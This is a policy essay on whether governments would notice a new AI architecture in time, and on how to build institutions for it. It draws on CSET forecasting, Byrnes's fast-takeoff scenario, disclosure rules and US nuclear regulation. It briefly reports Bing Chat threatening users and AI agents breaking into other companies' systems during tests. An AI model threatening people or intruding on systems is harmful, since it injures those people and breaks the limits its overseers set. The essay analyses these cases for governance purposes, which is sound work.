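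Dewey Murdick, who managed FUSE, later ran CSET. CSET's Map of Science groups papers into research clusters by their citations, so an analyst can see which clusters are growing quickly. In *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (2020), Richard Klavans, Kevin Boyack and Murdick used such clusters to predict which research communities would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. They checked hundreds of thousands of past forecasts. Their method beat FUSE's performance benchmarks in 6 of 9 major fields and 10 of 11 disciplines within computing.

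These are good results for a hard problem, but a fast-growing field isn't necessarily dangerous. A cluster also needs many papers that cite one another, so the method can detect an idea only after other researchers have taken it up. It would probably have found deep learning in the early 2010s, but it would be much less likely to find the low-compute learner if one company had developed the algorithm privately.

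Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments keep their own continuous records of publications, benchmark results, deployed systems and the main inputs to AI research, because they thought consulting experts occasionally was too slow. They suggested small pilot projects tied to a particular policy need, since a measurement team can easily produce figures that nobody in government uses.

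Some of their ideas fit the three test systems well. They point out that developers update AI systems frequently, so officials need to keep checking them. This applies directly to the continual learner. They also suggest competitions for industrial robots. Progress in robotics is hard to compare because laboratories use different physical set-ups and machines break, but a contest gives every entrant the same task. Amazon ran one from 2015 to 2017, in which robots had to pick items off shelves and stow them. An official contest of this kind might give early notice of the non-language agent, if its developer entered.

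Whittlestone and Clark say they aren't asking for privileged access to companies' internal work. They thought governments could learn enough from public sources, because the technologies then affecting society had been in research and development for well over a decade. For the low-compute learner, that assumption matters more than any detail of the monitoring. They also recommend tracking who uses large amounts of compute, which wouldn't help with that system.

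### What did governments notice between 2012 and 2022?

Three results from those years can serve as tests of how quickly governments react: the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in October 2012, the paper that introduced the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 in May 2020.

| Government document | What it covered | Time since the result |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council, *Global Trends 2030*, December 2012 | Robots, automation and large data sets, but not deep learning | 2 months after ImageNet |
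| White House, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, October 2016 | Explained deep learning and credited it with some of the most impressive recent advances | 4 years after ImageNet |
| European Commission, proposal for the AI Act, April 2021 | Listed deep learning as a technique, but had no rules for general-purpose AI and didn't mention transformers | 46 months after the transformer, 11 after GPT-3 |
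| Council of the EU, compromise text on the AI Act, November 2021 | Added an article on general-purpose AI systems | 53 months after the transformer, 18 after GPT-3 |

These four documents are prominent examples rather than a systematic sample, and they show only what governments wrote down, which may lag behind what individual officials knew. We cannot fairly expect a report from December 2012 to include a result from that October, and a law does not need to name the transformer. But the Commission proposed a general law on AI almost a year after GPT-3 without provisions for the kind of model that came to dominate the debate.

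Technical agencies did better. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for a programme called Deep Learning in 2009, three years before the ImageNet result. So part of the American government was paying for this research, but the knowledge hadn't reached the people writing about the future for the president, and *Global Trends 2030* left it out. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, closed the group that produced the *Global Trends* reports.

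Governments react much faster to public demonstrations than to papers, typically within months rather than years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in May the White House announced the workshops that led to its October report. In June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a committee of the House of Representatives questioned Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, about faked media. Britain announced its Foundation Model Taskforce five months after ChatGPT came out. Officials may have been planning some of this anyway, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

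Lawmakers responded to language models fast enough to leave some warning time. The Council's text came 53 months after the transformer paper, and ChatGPT came after 65, so lawmakers had started on rules for general-purpose AI a year before most people had heard of it. They had that year because the technology took so long to mature.

### The case for expecting no warning

Steven Byrnes thinks the next paradigm will mature much faster. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* has five steps, and each would remove at least one signal that officials might hope to see.

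1. The brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found, and an AI system using it would be far more capable than a language model.
2. A small group could find it. The people searching for it mostly experiment with toy models, and until shortly before they succeed their work will look like a minor specialism. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming today, which has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but gets little attention. Their papers and hiring would therefore not stand out.
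3. Training would need very little compute. Byrnes expects developers to use something like ten H100 chips, for perhaps a couple of weeks. No official could pick out a purchase that small.
4. Once the method did anything impressive, its developers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also Byrnes's upper limit for the whole period.
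5. The developers would probably not release anything before then. They wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips, and their engineers would have better things to do than prepare a product. There would be no customers to report incidents and no public demonstration.

The fourth step is the most surprising. Byrnes's reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing itself. He thinks any obstacle that stopped such a system from overtaking people would also have stopped it from doing anything impressive, so most of the work would come before anyone paid attention.

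If *D* is at most 24 months, an official reaction as fast as the Council's to GPT-3 would leave at most six months of warning, just enough to build one test, while one as slow as the White House's to deep learning would come at least two years too late. Byrnes doesn't rule out that a single training run could take the method from obscurity to superintelligence within a week. He guesses the paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but stresses that nobody knows.

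### Do new methods usually improve in public?

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These are weak comparisons to AI, because wheeled suitcases never had thousands of well-paid researchers working on them. He gives more weight to the human brain, which shows that a better algorithm exists. But we can't infer from the brain's existence how long engineers would spend with half-working versions of such an algorithm.

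A detailed reply posted beneath *Foom & Doom 1* objects that developers would first have a weaker, less efficient version of the new method, which they could combine with language models to get useful results early. The method would also first become practical on a very large cluster. The commenter expects someone with such a cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. In that case, officials would see a company they already knew buying chips and releasing products.

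The commenter also disputes the lesson from Go. Programs took many years to pass from amateur to champion level, and by a rough estimate even AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play. That increase would considerably delay a method that already needs a lot of compute, but it would hardly delay the one Byrnes has in mind, since 300 times ten chips is 3,000 chips, which a well-funded company could rent. So this objection holds only if Byrnes has underestimated how much compute the method needs.

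A similar argument starts from evolution, which can keep only changes that help an animal at the time. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of parts that were useful on their own, and engineers would probably find them one at a time. Byrnes accepts that early, worse versions will exist, but says they won't do anything that language models can't already do, so nobody will care about them.

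Both sides also appeal to the history of language models. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations one at a time in small experiments, they could explain less than a factor of ten of that gain, and a survey of other innovations added less than another factor of ten. They found that large training runs had gained much more from better algorithms than small runs had.

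Innovations that pay off only at large scale weaken the idea that AI always advances through hundreds of small improvements, but they also take years and a lot of money to exploit, so outsiders can watch it happen. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the popular story of a long series of improvements is somewhat misleading, and that whatever truth it has comes from language models' dependence on data and compute. If so, the history of language models is a poor guide to a method that needs little data or compute.

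Byrnes's full scenario needs all five steps to be right, and the fourth rests largely on an analogy with a game-playing program, so it is less likely than a slower and more visible change. But a government could lose most of its warning time even if he is only partly right. For example, if a small company took five years but sold no products along the way, officials might see only a few obscure papers instead of the demonstration that products would have given them.

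He also raises a problem for anyone who does notice. If details of the new method leaked, other people could copy it, and there would be even less time. Officials would need to warn their own testers without publishing the algorithm, so the secure interface for the EU's alerts may matter in practice.

### What do the challengers have to disclose?

Several well-funded companies are already looking for alternatives to today's language models, and officials know their names. Besides LeCun's AMI Labs, they include Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, and Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. Silver wants systems to learn from their own experience through reinforcement learning, an approach he and Richard Sutton had advocated in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. Safe Superintelligence had raised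 about $3 billion by April 2025 but has published almost nothing about its methods.

| Company | What it must disclose about itself | What it must disclose about its AI |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Paris) | Directors and accounts, to the French company registers | To the European Commission, within two weeks, if a general-purpose model for the EU market has passed 10^25 FLOP or will do so |
| Safe Superintelligence (Palo Alto and Tel Aviv) | Usually a short notice to the SEC when it sells shares | To California, mainly critical safety incidents and a report at release, if a model exceeds 10^26 operations |
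| Ineffable Intelligence (London) | Directors, main owners, new shares and accounts, to Companies House | Nothing under any specific British AI law |

The EU's rules would also cover the second and third companies if they put a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires investors to notify the government when they take more than a quarter of a company in certain areas of AI. The review that follows could bring in officials who understand the technology, but several investors with smaller stakes could fund a company without triggering it.

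An official who read all these filings would learn who controlled the companies and roughly how much money they had. The companies don't have to disclose in them how their systems learn. The AI duties depend mostly on compute or on a release, and Safe Superintelligence said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, although Sutskever has since said that the plan could change. If any of the three companies found an algorithm that worked at 10^24 FLOP, it could keep the result secret indefinitely without breaking these rules.

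The companies would probably answer a voluntary request, though. UK AISI could ask Ineffable Intelligence for a briefing twice a year, and LeCun readily describes his plans. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers three weeks after its enforcement powers began. So officials can move quickly when they know whom to ask, and well-funded newcomers are fairly easy to list. The small company behind the low-compute learner would not be on the list, since it could pay for its training run without a billion-dollar investor.

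### More papers and more secrets

Researchers submit tens of thousands of papers a month to the preprint server arXiv, in AI, physics, mathematics and other subjects. Suppose 20,000 of them concern AI and one contains the idea behind the next paradigm. If a filter catches that paper but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 200 false alarms a month. One expert spending an hour on each would need a little over a month to read them, so the volume alone doesn't make monitoring hopeless.

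It is much harder to pick out the papers that could lead to a new paradigm. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented the design mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and a reader at the time could have understood every word without foreseeing ChatGPT. To see what else the method could do, someone would have had to try it on larger and more varied problems. A government team could run such experiments for a handful of papers a month, especially if the methods needed little compute, and it would learn more from them than from counting citations.

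Companies also publish less than they used to. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. But secrecy can itself be a signal. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that other countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A research map like CSET's could flag a group of specialists who all stopped publishing at once. However, AI researchers now stop publishing whenever they join a secretive company, so this would also produce many false alarms.

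When AI systems carry out the research, a small team needs even fewer people, so officials can learn much less from its hiring. But a team that rents its AI agents from OpenAI or Anthropic leaves records with a company that governments already deal with. Those companies could look for customers testing unusually powerful learning algorithms, much as they look for hackers. They would need a description of what to search for, and customers with legitimate trade secrets would object. A team running an open-weight model on its own chips would leave no such records.

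*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, without better visibility, someone could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It recommends protecting whistleblowers and requiring reports of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Reporting duties would mostly reach companies that governments already know, and a rule on stockpiles would probably miss a developer with only ten chips. Whistleblowers could expose a company of any size. The EU's AI Office has had an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025, and officials could learn more about an unpublished algorithm from one employee's message than from a year of reading papers, provided the person who opened it recognised what the employee was describing.

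## How did nuclear regulators adapt to new kinds of reactor?

A government that notices a new technology in time still has to adapt its rules to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, wrote its rules for reactors cooled with ordinary water. Companies later began to plan reactors that use gas, liquid metal or molten salt instead, and the NRC has spent more than a decade adapting its rules to them. It published its work along the way, so anyone can count how many of the old rules carried over and see how long it took to replace the rest.

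### Water, sodium, gas and salt

In an ordinary reactor, splitting uranium atoms heats water, which also slows the neutrons down and so keeps the reaction going. In the most common design, the water is at about 300°C and stays liquid only because it is under roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a pipe breaks, much of the water suddenly turns to steam, so the plant needs emergency cooling and a strong containment building. A sodium-cooled reactor works at close to atmospheric pressure, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. The gas-cooled design that the NRC studied uses helium, and its fuel is made of tiny coated particles that should hold in the radioactive material even if the cooling fails. In some molten salt reactors, the fuel is a liquid.

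### How many of the design criteria carried over?

The NRC's 55 general design criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants, on subjects from earthquakes to radioactive releases. For other reactors they serve only as guidance, and each applicant proposes its own criteria. The NRC's *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2018) adapts the 55 criteria into a generic set for six types of reactor, a set for sodium-cooled reactors and a set for gas-cooled ones. The table gives counts of the results and their rounded shares of the original 55.

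| What happened to the criteria | Generic set | Sodium | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as they stood | 15 (27%) | 13 (24%) | 11 (20%) |
| Reworded | 39 (71%) | 41 (75%) | 27 (49%) |
| Merged into another criterion | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| Dropped as not applicable | 0 | 0 | 16 (29%) |
| Newly written | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Only a fifth to a quarter of the criteria carried over word for word. Including reworded criteria raises the share to 98% for sodium-cooled reactors and 69% for gas-cooled reactors.

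Ten criteria stayed the same in all three sets. They cover matters that don't depend on the coolant, such as quality records, natural disasters, keeping the emergency shutdown system separate from the ordinary controls, and preventing a chain reaction in stored fuel. Sodium brings new dangers, so it needed ten new criteria, which cover leak detection, reactions between sodium and water, and the heaters that stop the sodium from solidifying. For the gas reactor, staff dropped the whole chapter on containment buildings, along with eight criteria on cooling and related systems.

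The count gives small and large changes equal weight. In the criterion on fire protection, staff mostly replaced examples of places in a water-cooled plant with a general phrase about important equipment. Replacing the containment building with coated fuel particles was a much larger change, and staff noted that the commissioners might have to approve it as a policy decision. Staff also assumed from the start that the safety objective behind every criterion still applied, so the high share of adapted criteria partly reflects their method.

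The gas reactor is the closest parallel to the non-language agent, because whole groups of requirements had nothing in its design to apply to. But a reactor designer who leaves out a criterion has to justify the omission on safety grounds, whereas an AI company whose model falls outside the European Commission's indicative criterion has no such duty.

This work took four years and nine months. The NRC and the Energy Department began it in July 2013, and the department and its national laboratories delivered a proposal in December 2014. The NRC then asked for comments twice, received more than 470, and published the final guide in April 2018. Its staff already had experience with sodium-cooled and gas-cooled designs, which they had been reviewing since at least 1983. They wrote specific criteria only for those two types because the other designs weren't mature enough. A designer who used liquid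 fuel might still have to write new criteria.

### Seven years for a new rulebook

Design criteria are a small part of reactor regulation. Most of the rest was in two sets of rules, Part 50 from 1956 and Part 52 from 1989. The NRC sought comments on a new framework in 2006 but did not adopt one. In January 2019, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act required the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" alternative that applicants could choose to use. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) gives a deadline of the end of 2027.

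| Step | Date | Months since the law |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners tell staff to write the rule | October 2020 | 21 |
| Staff release a full draft | September 2022 | 44 |
| Commissioners decide what to change | March 2024 | 62 |
| NRC publishes the proposed rule | October 2024 | 69 |
| Commissioners approve the final rule, Part 53 | March 2026 | 86 |
| Part 53 takes effect | April 2026 | 87 |

The total is about seven and a quarter years, less than the nine years the Department of Agriculture took to replace its plant-pest trigger and more than the roughly five years the Commerce Department took to replace its measure of computer speed. The NRC finished almost two years before the deadline (NRC, 2026).

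Much of the delay came from a dispute over how different the new rules should be. The staff's 2022 draft contained two frameworks, one based on analysing each design's risks and a more prescriptive one called "Framework B". The Breakthrough Institute, a research centre that favours nuclear power, complained in *NRC Staff Whiffs On Nuclear Licensing Modernization* that the 1,252-page draft largely reproduced the rules it was supposed to improve on.

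The NRC dropped Framework B from Part 53 before it published the proposed rule. Critics said in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* that the commissioners might have rescued a rule that companies were unlikely to use. Industry groups then asked for further cuts. Utility Dive reported that many commenters, though not all, wanted a less prescriptive rule.

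The final rule requires applicants to identify what could go wrong and show that the design meets general safety standards, usually with a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely various chains of failures are and how much harm they would do. It no longer requires a separate study of what would happen if an aircraft hit the plant. According to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, the NRC considered the general risk assessment sufficient.

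Part 53 still needs supporting guidance. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the record of the commissioners' decision, told staff to write some of it after the rule's publication and to report in late 2027 on how they would handle approaches that licensing hasn't traditionally used. Perkins Coie, a law firm, warns that the first applicants will have to prove their designs safe without precedents to follow. General rules can therefore cover a new technology before anyone knows in detail how to comply with them.

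### Exemptions in the meantime

Companies didn't have to wait for Part 53, because they could apply under the old rules and request exemptions from requirements that didn't fit. Kairos Power received a permit for a small test reactor cooled with molten salt in December 2023. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. NRC staff had submitted their statement in support of a construction permit for that plant by December 2025, three months before the commissioners approved Part 53.

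Exemption requests take time for both applicants and the NRC. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) estimates that without Part 53, each applicant would have requested about ten exemptions from the fitness-for-duty rules alone, which cover matters such as drug and alcohol testing. It estimates that avoiding those requests would save the industry and the NRC a combined total of about $3.6 million in present value across all expected applications.

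Some old rules fitted new reactors so badly that an applicant would have needed exemptions from a large part of them. The NRC had always treated loading fuel as the start of a reactor's operation, which made sense when every plant received its fuel on site. But a company that wanted to fuel small reactors in a factory and ship them to customers would have needed an operating licence for a reactor still on the factory floor. Part 53 lets a manufacturer load the fuel under a manufacturing licence, as long as the reactor has features that prevent a chain reaction. Access agreements tied to an AI system's release date could have a similar problem with robots.

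Exemptions work as a stopgap because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. If a rule doesn't fit a new reactor, the applicant can't get a licence until officials waive the rule, so the applicant raises the problem. Exemptions would be of little use for the low-compute learner, because officials would need to add duties rather than waive them.

### New software and trained reviewers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks applicants' safety calculations with its own computer models, most of which it had developed for water-cooled plants. In December 2016 it published a strategy for preparing to review other designs. It extended MELCOR, its main software for simulating severe accidents, and used Energy Department programs for much of the other software it needed. In 2021 and 2022 staff publicly demonstrated the extended software on gas-cooled, sodium-cooled and molten salt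 designs, so preparing the software took about five years. Training began sooner, in late 2017, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory taught NRC staff a short course on molten salt reactors. The laboratory had run an experimental one in the 1960s. Courses on sodium-cooled and gas-cooled reactors followed in 2019.

Congress paid for these preparations separately from the fees that the NRC charges the industry. The amount rose from about $5 million in 2017 to about $23 million in 2022, more than twice the American AI institute's entire budget.

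The NRC's regulatory analysis estimates that Part 53 will save a net $152 million in present value over 66 years, with about 85% of the savings going to industry. The estimate excludes the cost of writing the rule, which the agency had already paid. Only about 2% of the gross savings come from avoiding fitness-for-duty exemptions. Much larger amounts come from simpler applications, more flexible earthquake analysis and having to protect fewer digital devices against hackers. The estimate therefore includes savings from lighter requirements as well as from no longer using rules written for another technology.

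### Did the institution save time or waste it?

In the NRC's favour, it already had legal authority over every kind of reactor, nearly 3,000 staff, radiation limits and a procedure for hearings. Part 53, the new rulebook, kept all the existing types of licence and most of the construction rules. The agency could also approve new designs while it was still debating Part 53.

A new agency can move faster, though. The United Arab Emirates founded its nuclear regulator in 2009 and licensed construction of its first two power reactors in July 2012. But South Korea had already approved the water-cooled design, and the regulator hired experienced foreigners. Copying another country's rules wouldn't have worked for a design that nobody had reviewed.

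Critics of the NRC argue that its staff kept returning to what they knew. The best evidence for this is the 2022 draft, because even the commissioners wanted something simpler. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* adds that only two reactors approved under the 1989 process have started operating in nearly 40 years. That is weak evidence about how the NRC adapts to new technology, since both reactors are water-cooled, and cheap natural gas and huge cost overruns also deterred buyers.

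It is also unclear how much the public lost because of the delay. The NRC expects new designs to have larger safety margins, but Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists concluded in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) that most non-water reactors wouldn't be significantly safer than today's. Nobody has yet shown that the new reactors are cheaper to build, either. The stronger complaint is that uncertainty about the rules may have stopped some companies from applying, but this effect is very hard to measure.

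Political pressure has since sped up the NRC's rulemaking. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a complete rewrite of the agency's rules. Ten months later, all five commissioners voted for Part 53. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a further 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Sonal Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). It issued eight proposals in July and August, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Some of that speed will come from rules that fit new reactors better, and some from asking applicants for less. It will take years of operating experience to show whether the NRC gave up anything important.

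A recent change at the NRC could be useful to AI institutes. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency's independent safety committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. This reserves the scarcest experts for the designs that ordinary reviewers understand least, but it depends on someone correctly identifying those designs.

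### How reactors differ from AI

Reactors take so long to build that a regulator can spend seven years writing a rule and still finish before the plant opens. Construction of the most recent American one, Vogtle 4 in Georgia, lasted about ten years. By contrast, a thousand chips could train the low-compute learner in a month. If Steven Byrnes is right that developers could go from the key result to superintelligence within two years, a rulebook begun at that result that took as long as Part 53 would arrive at least five years after superintelligence.

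The physics was also known. Gas and sodium reactors had produced electricity in the United States by the 1960s, and the sodium reactor Fermi 1, near Detroit, had partly melted down in 1966, so engineers could learn from accidents as well as calculations. Part 53 relies heavily on that knowledge, since a probabilistic risk assessment needs estimates of how often pumps, valves and people fail. Nobody could make comparable estimates for a continual learner, because its chance of doing something dangerous would depend on what it had recently learned.

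Most importantly, companies needed the regulator's approval to build a reactor. When Oklo applied in 2020 to build a small reactor cooled without water, the NRC asked for more information about possible accidents, judged the answers inadequate, and refused the application in January 2022, so Oklo couldn't build the plant. An AI developer that gives CAISI too little information, or none, can usually release its system anyway.

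## Is it better to build institutions now or to wait for the next architecture?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) existed for decades before companies proposed the latest reactors, and it still needed more than seven years to write rules that fit them. One possible lesson is that governments should start building AI institutions early, because the work is slow. Another is that the NRC's staff stuck to the old rules because they already had them, so governments should write few rules for AI until they know what the next architecture looks like.

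### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980. He argued that a new technology is easy to control while nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but that by the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

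A change of architecture could cause both difficulties at once. Officials would know little about the new systems, and the companies, certifiers and regulators that had adapted to the old rules would still defend those rules.

Collingridge thought governments could cope with the dilemma by keeping several options open and preferring small decisions that they could quickly reverse. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody could estimate that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less money would be lost if they failed. He was writing about technologies, but the advice also suits institutions. A minister can redirect thirty testers in a week, while changing a statute may take years.

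In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience and concluded that governments had done much better than its starkest version predicts. They did well when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, because "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". This is a good reason for AI institutes to employ chemists and virologists now, whatever architecture comes next.

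Parson also counts nuclear power, one of Collingridge's main examples, as a success. A small number of competent organisations ran the plants and built in several layers of protection. This is less encouraging for the low-compute learner, whose developer might be one of thousands of small companies. Parson lists AI among the hardest cases, which are technologies so loosely defined that rules tend to cover too much or too little.

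### The case for building now

People who want to build now argue that governments learn by doing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce information, and list 15 goals for such rules.

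Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. That position was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, because AI agents have since broken into other companies' systems during tests. The risk is no longer hypothetical, at least for hacking.

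In the EU, postponing rules has also postponed learning from them. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, describes two pilot projects but gives only a hypothetical account of how their lessons would reach European officials. The July 2026 amendment gave countries until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under official supervision, and delayed most duties for high-risk systems, so neither has yet produced mature evidence. If the architecture changed in 2028, some national regulators might have only a year of practice.

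Delay can also make problems harder to fix. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that harm can multiply in complex systems, which would make late action "orders of magnitude costlier than early intervention". This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured the effect for a change of AI architecture. Mistakes made by acting early can also spread.

### The case for waiting

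Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has made the most developed case for waiting. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "you can't govern the technology until you have a better sense of" its shape and economics. He fears that we will "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". For example, future systems might learn during use by reading ever longer records of past work, or by changing their own weights. Ball thinks these two kinds of system would need completely different rules, and only the system that changes its weights is the continual learner. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a commercial interest in the question.

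Ball's best example is Senate Bill 1047, a stricter Californian safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill relied on training compute, and OpenAI's first reasoning models probably fell outside it. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that the bill "was therefore becoming outdated before it even became law". In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht similarly complains that the EU kept aiming the AI Act at the technology of the day, only for the technology to move on. He admits that he also doesn't know which kind of AI the United States should regulate for.

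In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the debate on existential risk "very premature until we have a design" for a system that learns as well as a cat, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He compared regulating AI to regulating aviation before modern aircraft existed.

Governments regulated aviation before modern aircraft existed. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, when many planes were still wood-and-fabric biplanes. The successor to the office responsible certified the Boeing 707 jet in 1958. Officials in 1926 had real aircraft and crashes to study, so the example supports building institutions around an early version of a technology, but it doesn't show that they could have written good rules for jets in advance.

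LeCun's view also depends on his prediction that new designs will be much more controllable than language models, which he made in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Waiting would do little harm if he is right, but if he is wrong, people would lack the institutions when they most needed them.

Old institutions can also give false assurance. The US Office of Thrift Supervision specialised in savings banks, but it also supervised the insurance group AIG, which owned one. Another part of AIG sold credit default swaps, a newer product that pays out when a borrower fails to repay. In 2009, after the government had rescued AIG, the agency's acting director told Congress that it hadn't foreseen how much risk was building up. Because AIG officially had a supervisor, others may have been less likely to examine it. An AI institute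 that reported good results on its language-model tests could similarly discourage scrutiny while a robot developer prepared a system the institute couldn't test.

Another objection is that rules favour large companies. LeCun warned of "regulatory capture" in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reports that LeCun was still defending open-source AI against regulation at a UN event this year. He had commercial reasons both times, since Meta released its models openly and he now runs a challenger. But there is independent evidence for the effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors a week after the EU's GDPR privacy law took effect. Websites were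 more likely to drop small suppliers, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year.

Exempting small developers, as California does, avoids much of this problem. But lawmakers can't fully protect small companies from paperwork and also regulate the one that turns out to be dangerous.

Finally, an early fight can use up political support. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after reasoning models impressed him. The first bill's defeat didn't prevent a second attempt, though the law that passed requires less.

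### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the strictest controls but still want governments to prepare. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect AI to change society gradually, because organisations need time to adopt it and won't trust it with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones.

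"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which it defines as "taking actions now to improve our ability to deal with unexpected developments", and sorts the measures into four groups. The first strengthens society generally, for example by protecting the free press. The second builds the technical expertise and other knowledge and skills that governments need. The third includes early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The paper calls these three groups "no regret" policies because they should help whatever happens to AI. The fourth, which includes releasing models openly, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends this group cautiously and says policymakers should be ready to change course.

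In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They were replying to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which argued that AI's unpredictable dangers might justify extraordinary controls. They point out that governments didn't have to rebuild the nuclear nonproliferation regime every few years, because it could rely on enriched uranium being hard to make. AI has no such physical bottleneck, so one breakthrough that made training cheaper could break a regime based on scarcity. An architecture that needed little compute to learn would be such a breakthrough.

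The main weakness of their plan is that it needs many public bodies to do ordinary work well, which they admit the American government isn't known for. Building resilience might also take too long if a new system became dangerous within months. But they accept some early testing, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

The two camps therefore disagree less about institutes than about binding rules. Ball criticised compute thresholds but, in the same post, urged policymakers to create new institutions and capabilities. Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, calls a similar programme "radical optionality". He wants governments to gain the ability to respond "without creating any significant barriers to technological progress". Expert staff and good tests fit that description better than a detailed licensing law would.

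### A simple model of timing

A small model shows when earlier building would help. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that

- *T* is the number of years needed to build a working regime from nothing;
- *r* is the share of an existing regime that carries over to the new architecture;
- *W* is the warning time in years before the new systems become dangerous;
- *d* is the delay that old rules cause, for instance because officials must first repeal them.

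The public is unprotected for *T* − *W* years if no institutions are built before the architecture changes, and for (1 − *r*)*T* + *d* − *W* years if they are. A negative result in either case counts as zero.

| *T* | *r* | *W* | *d* | Unprotected without earlier building | Unprotected with earlier building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 years | 1 year |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 years | 3 years |
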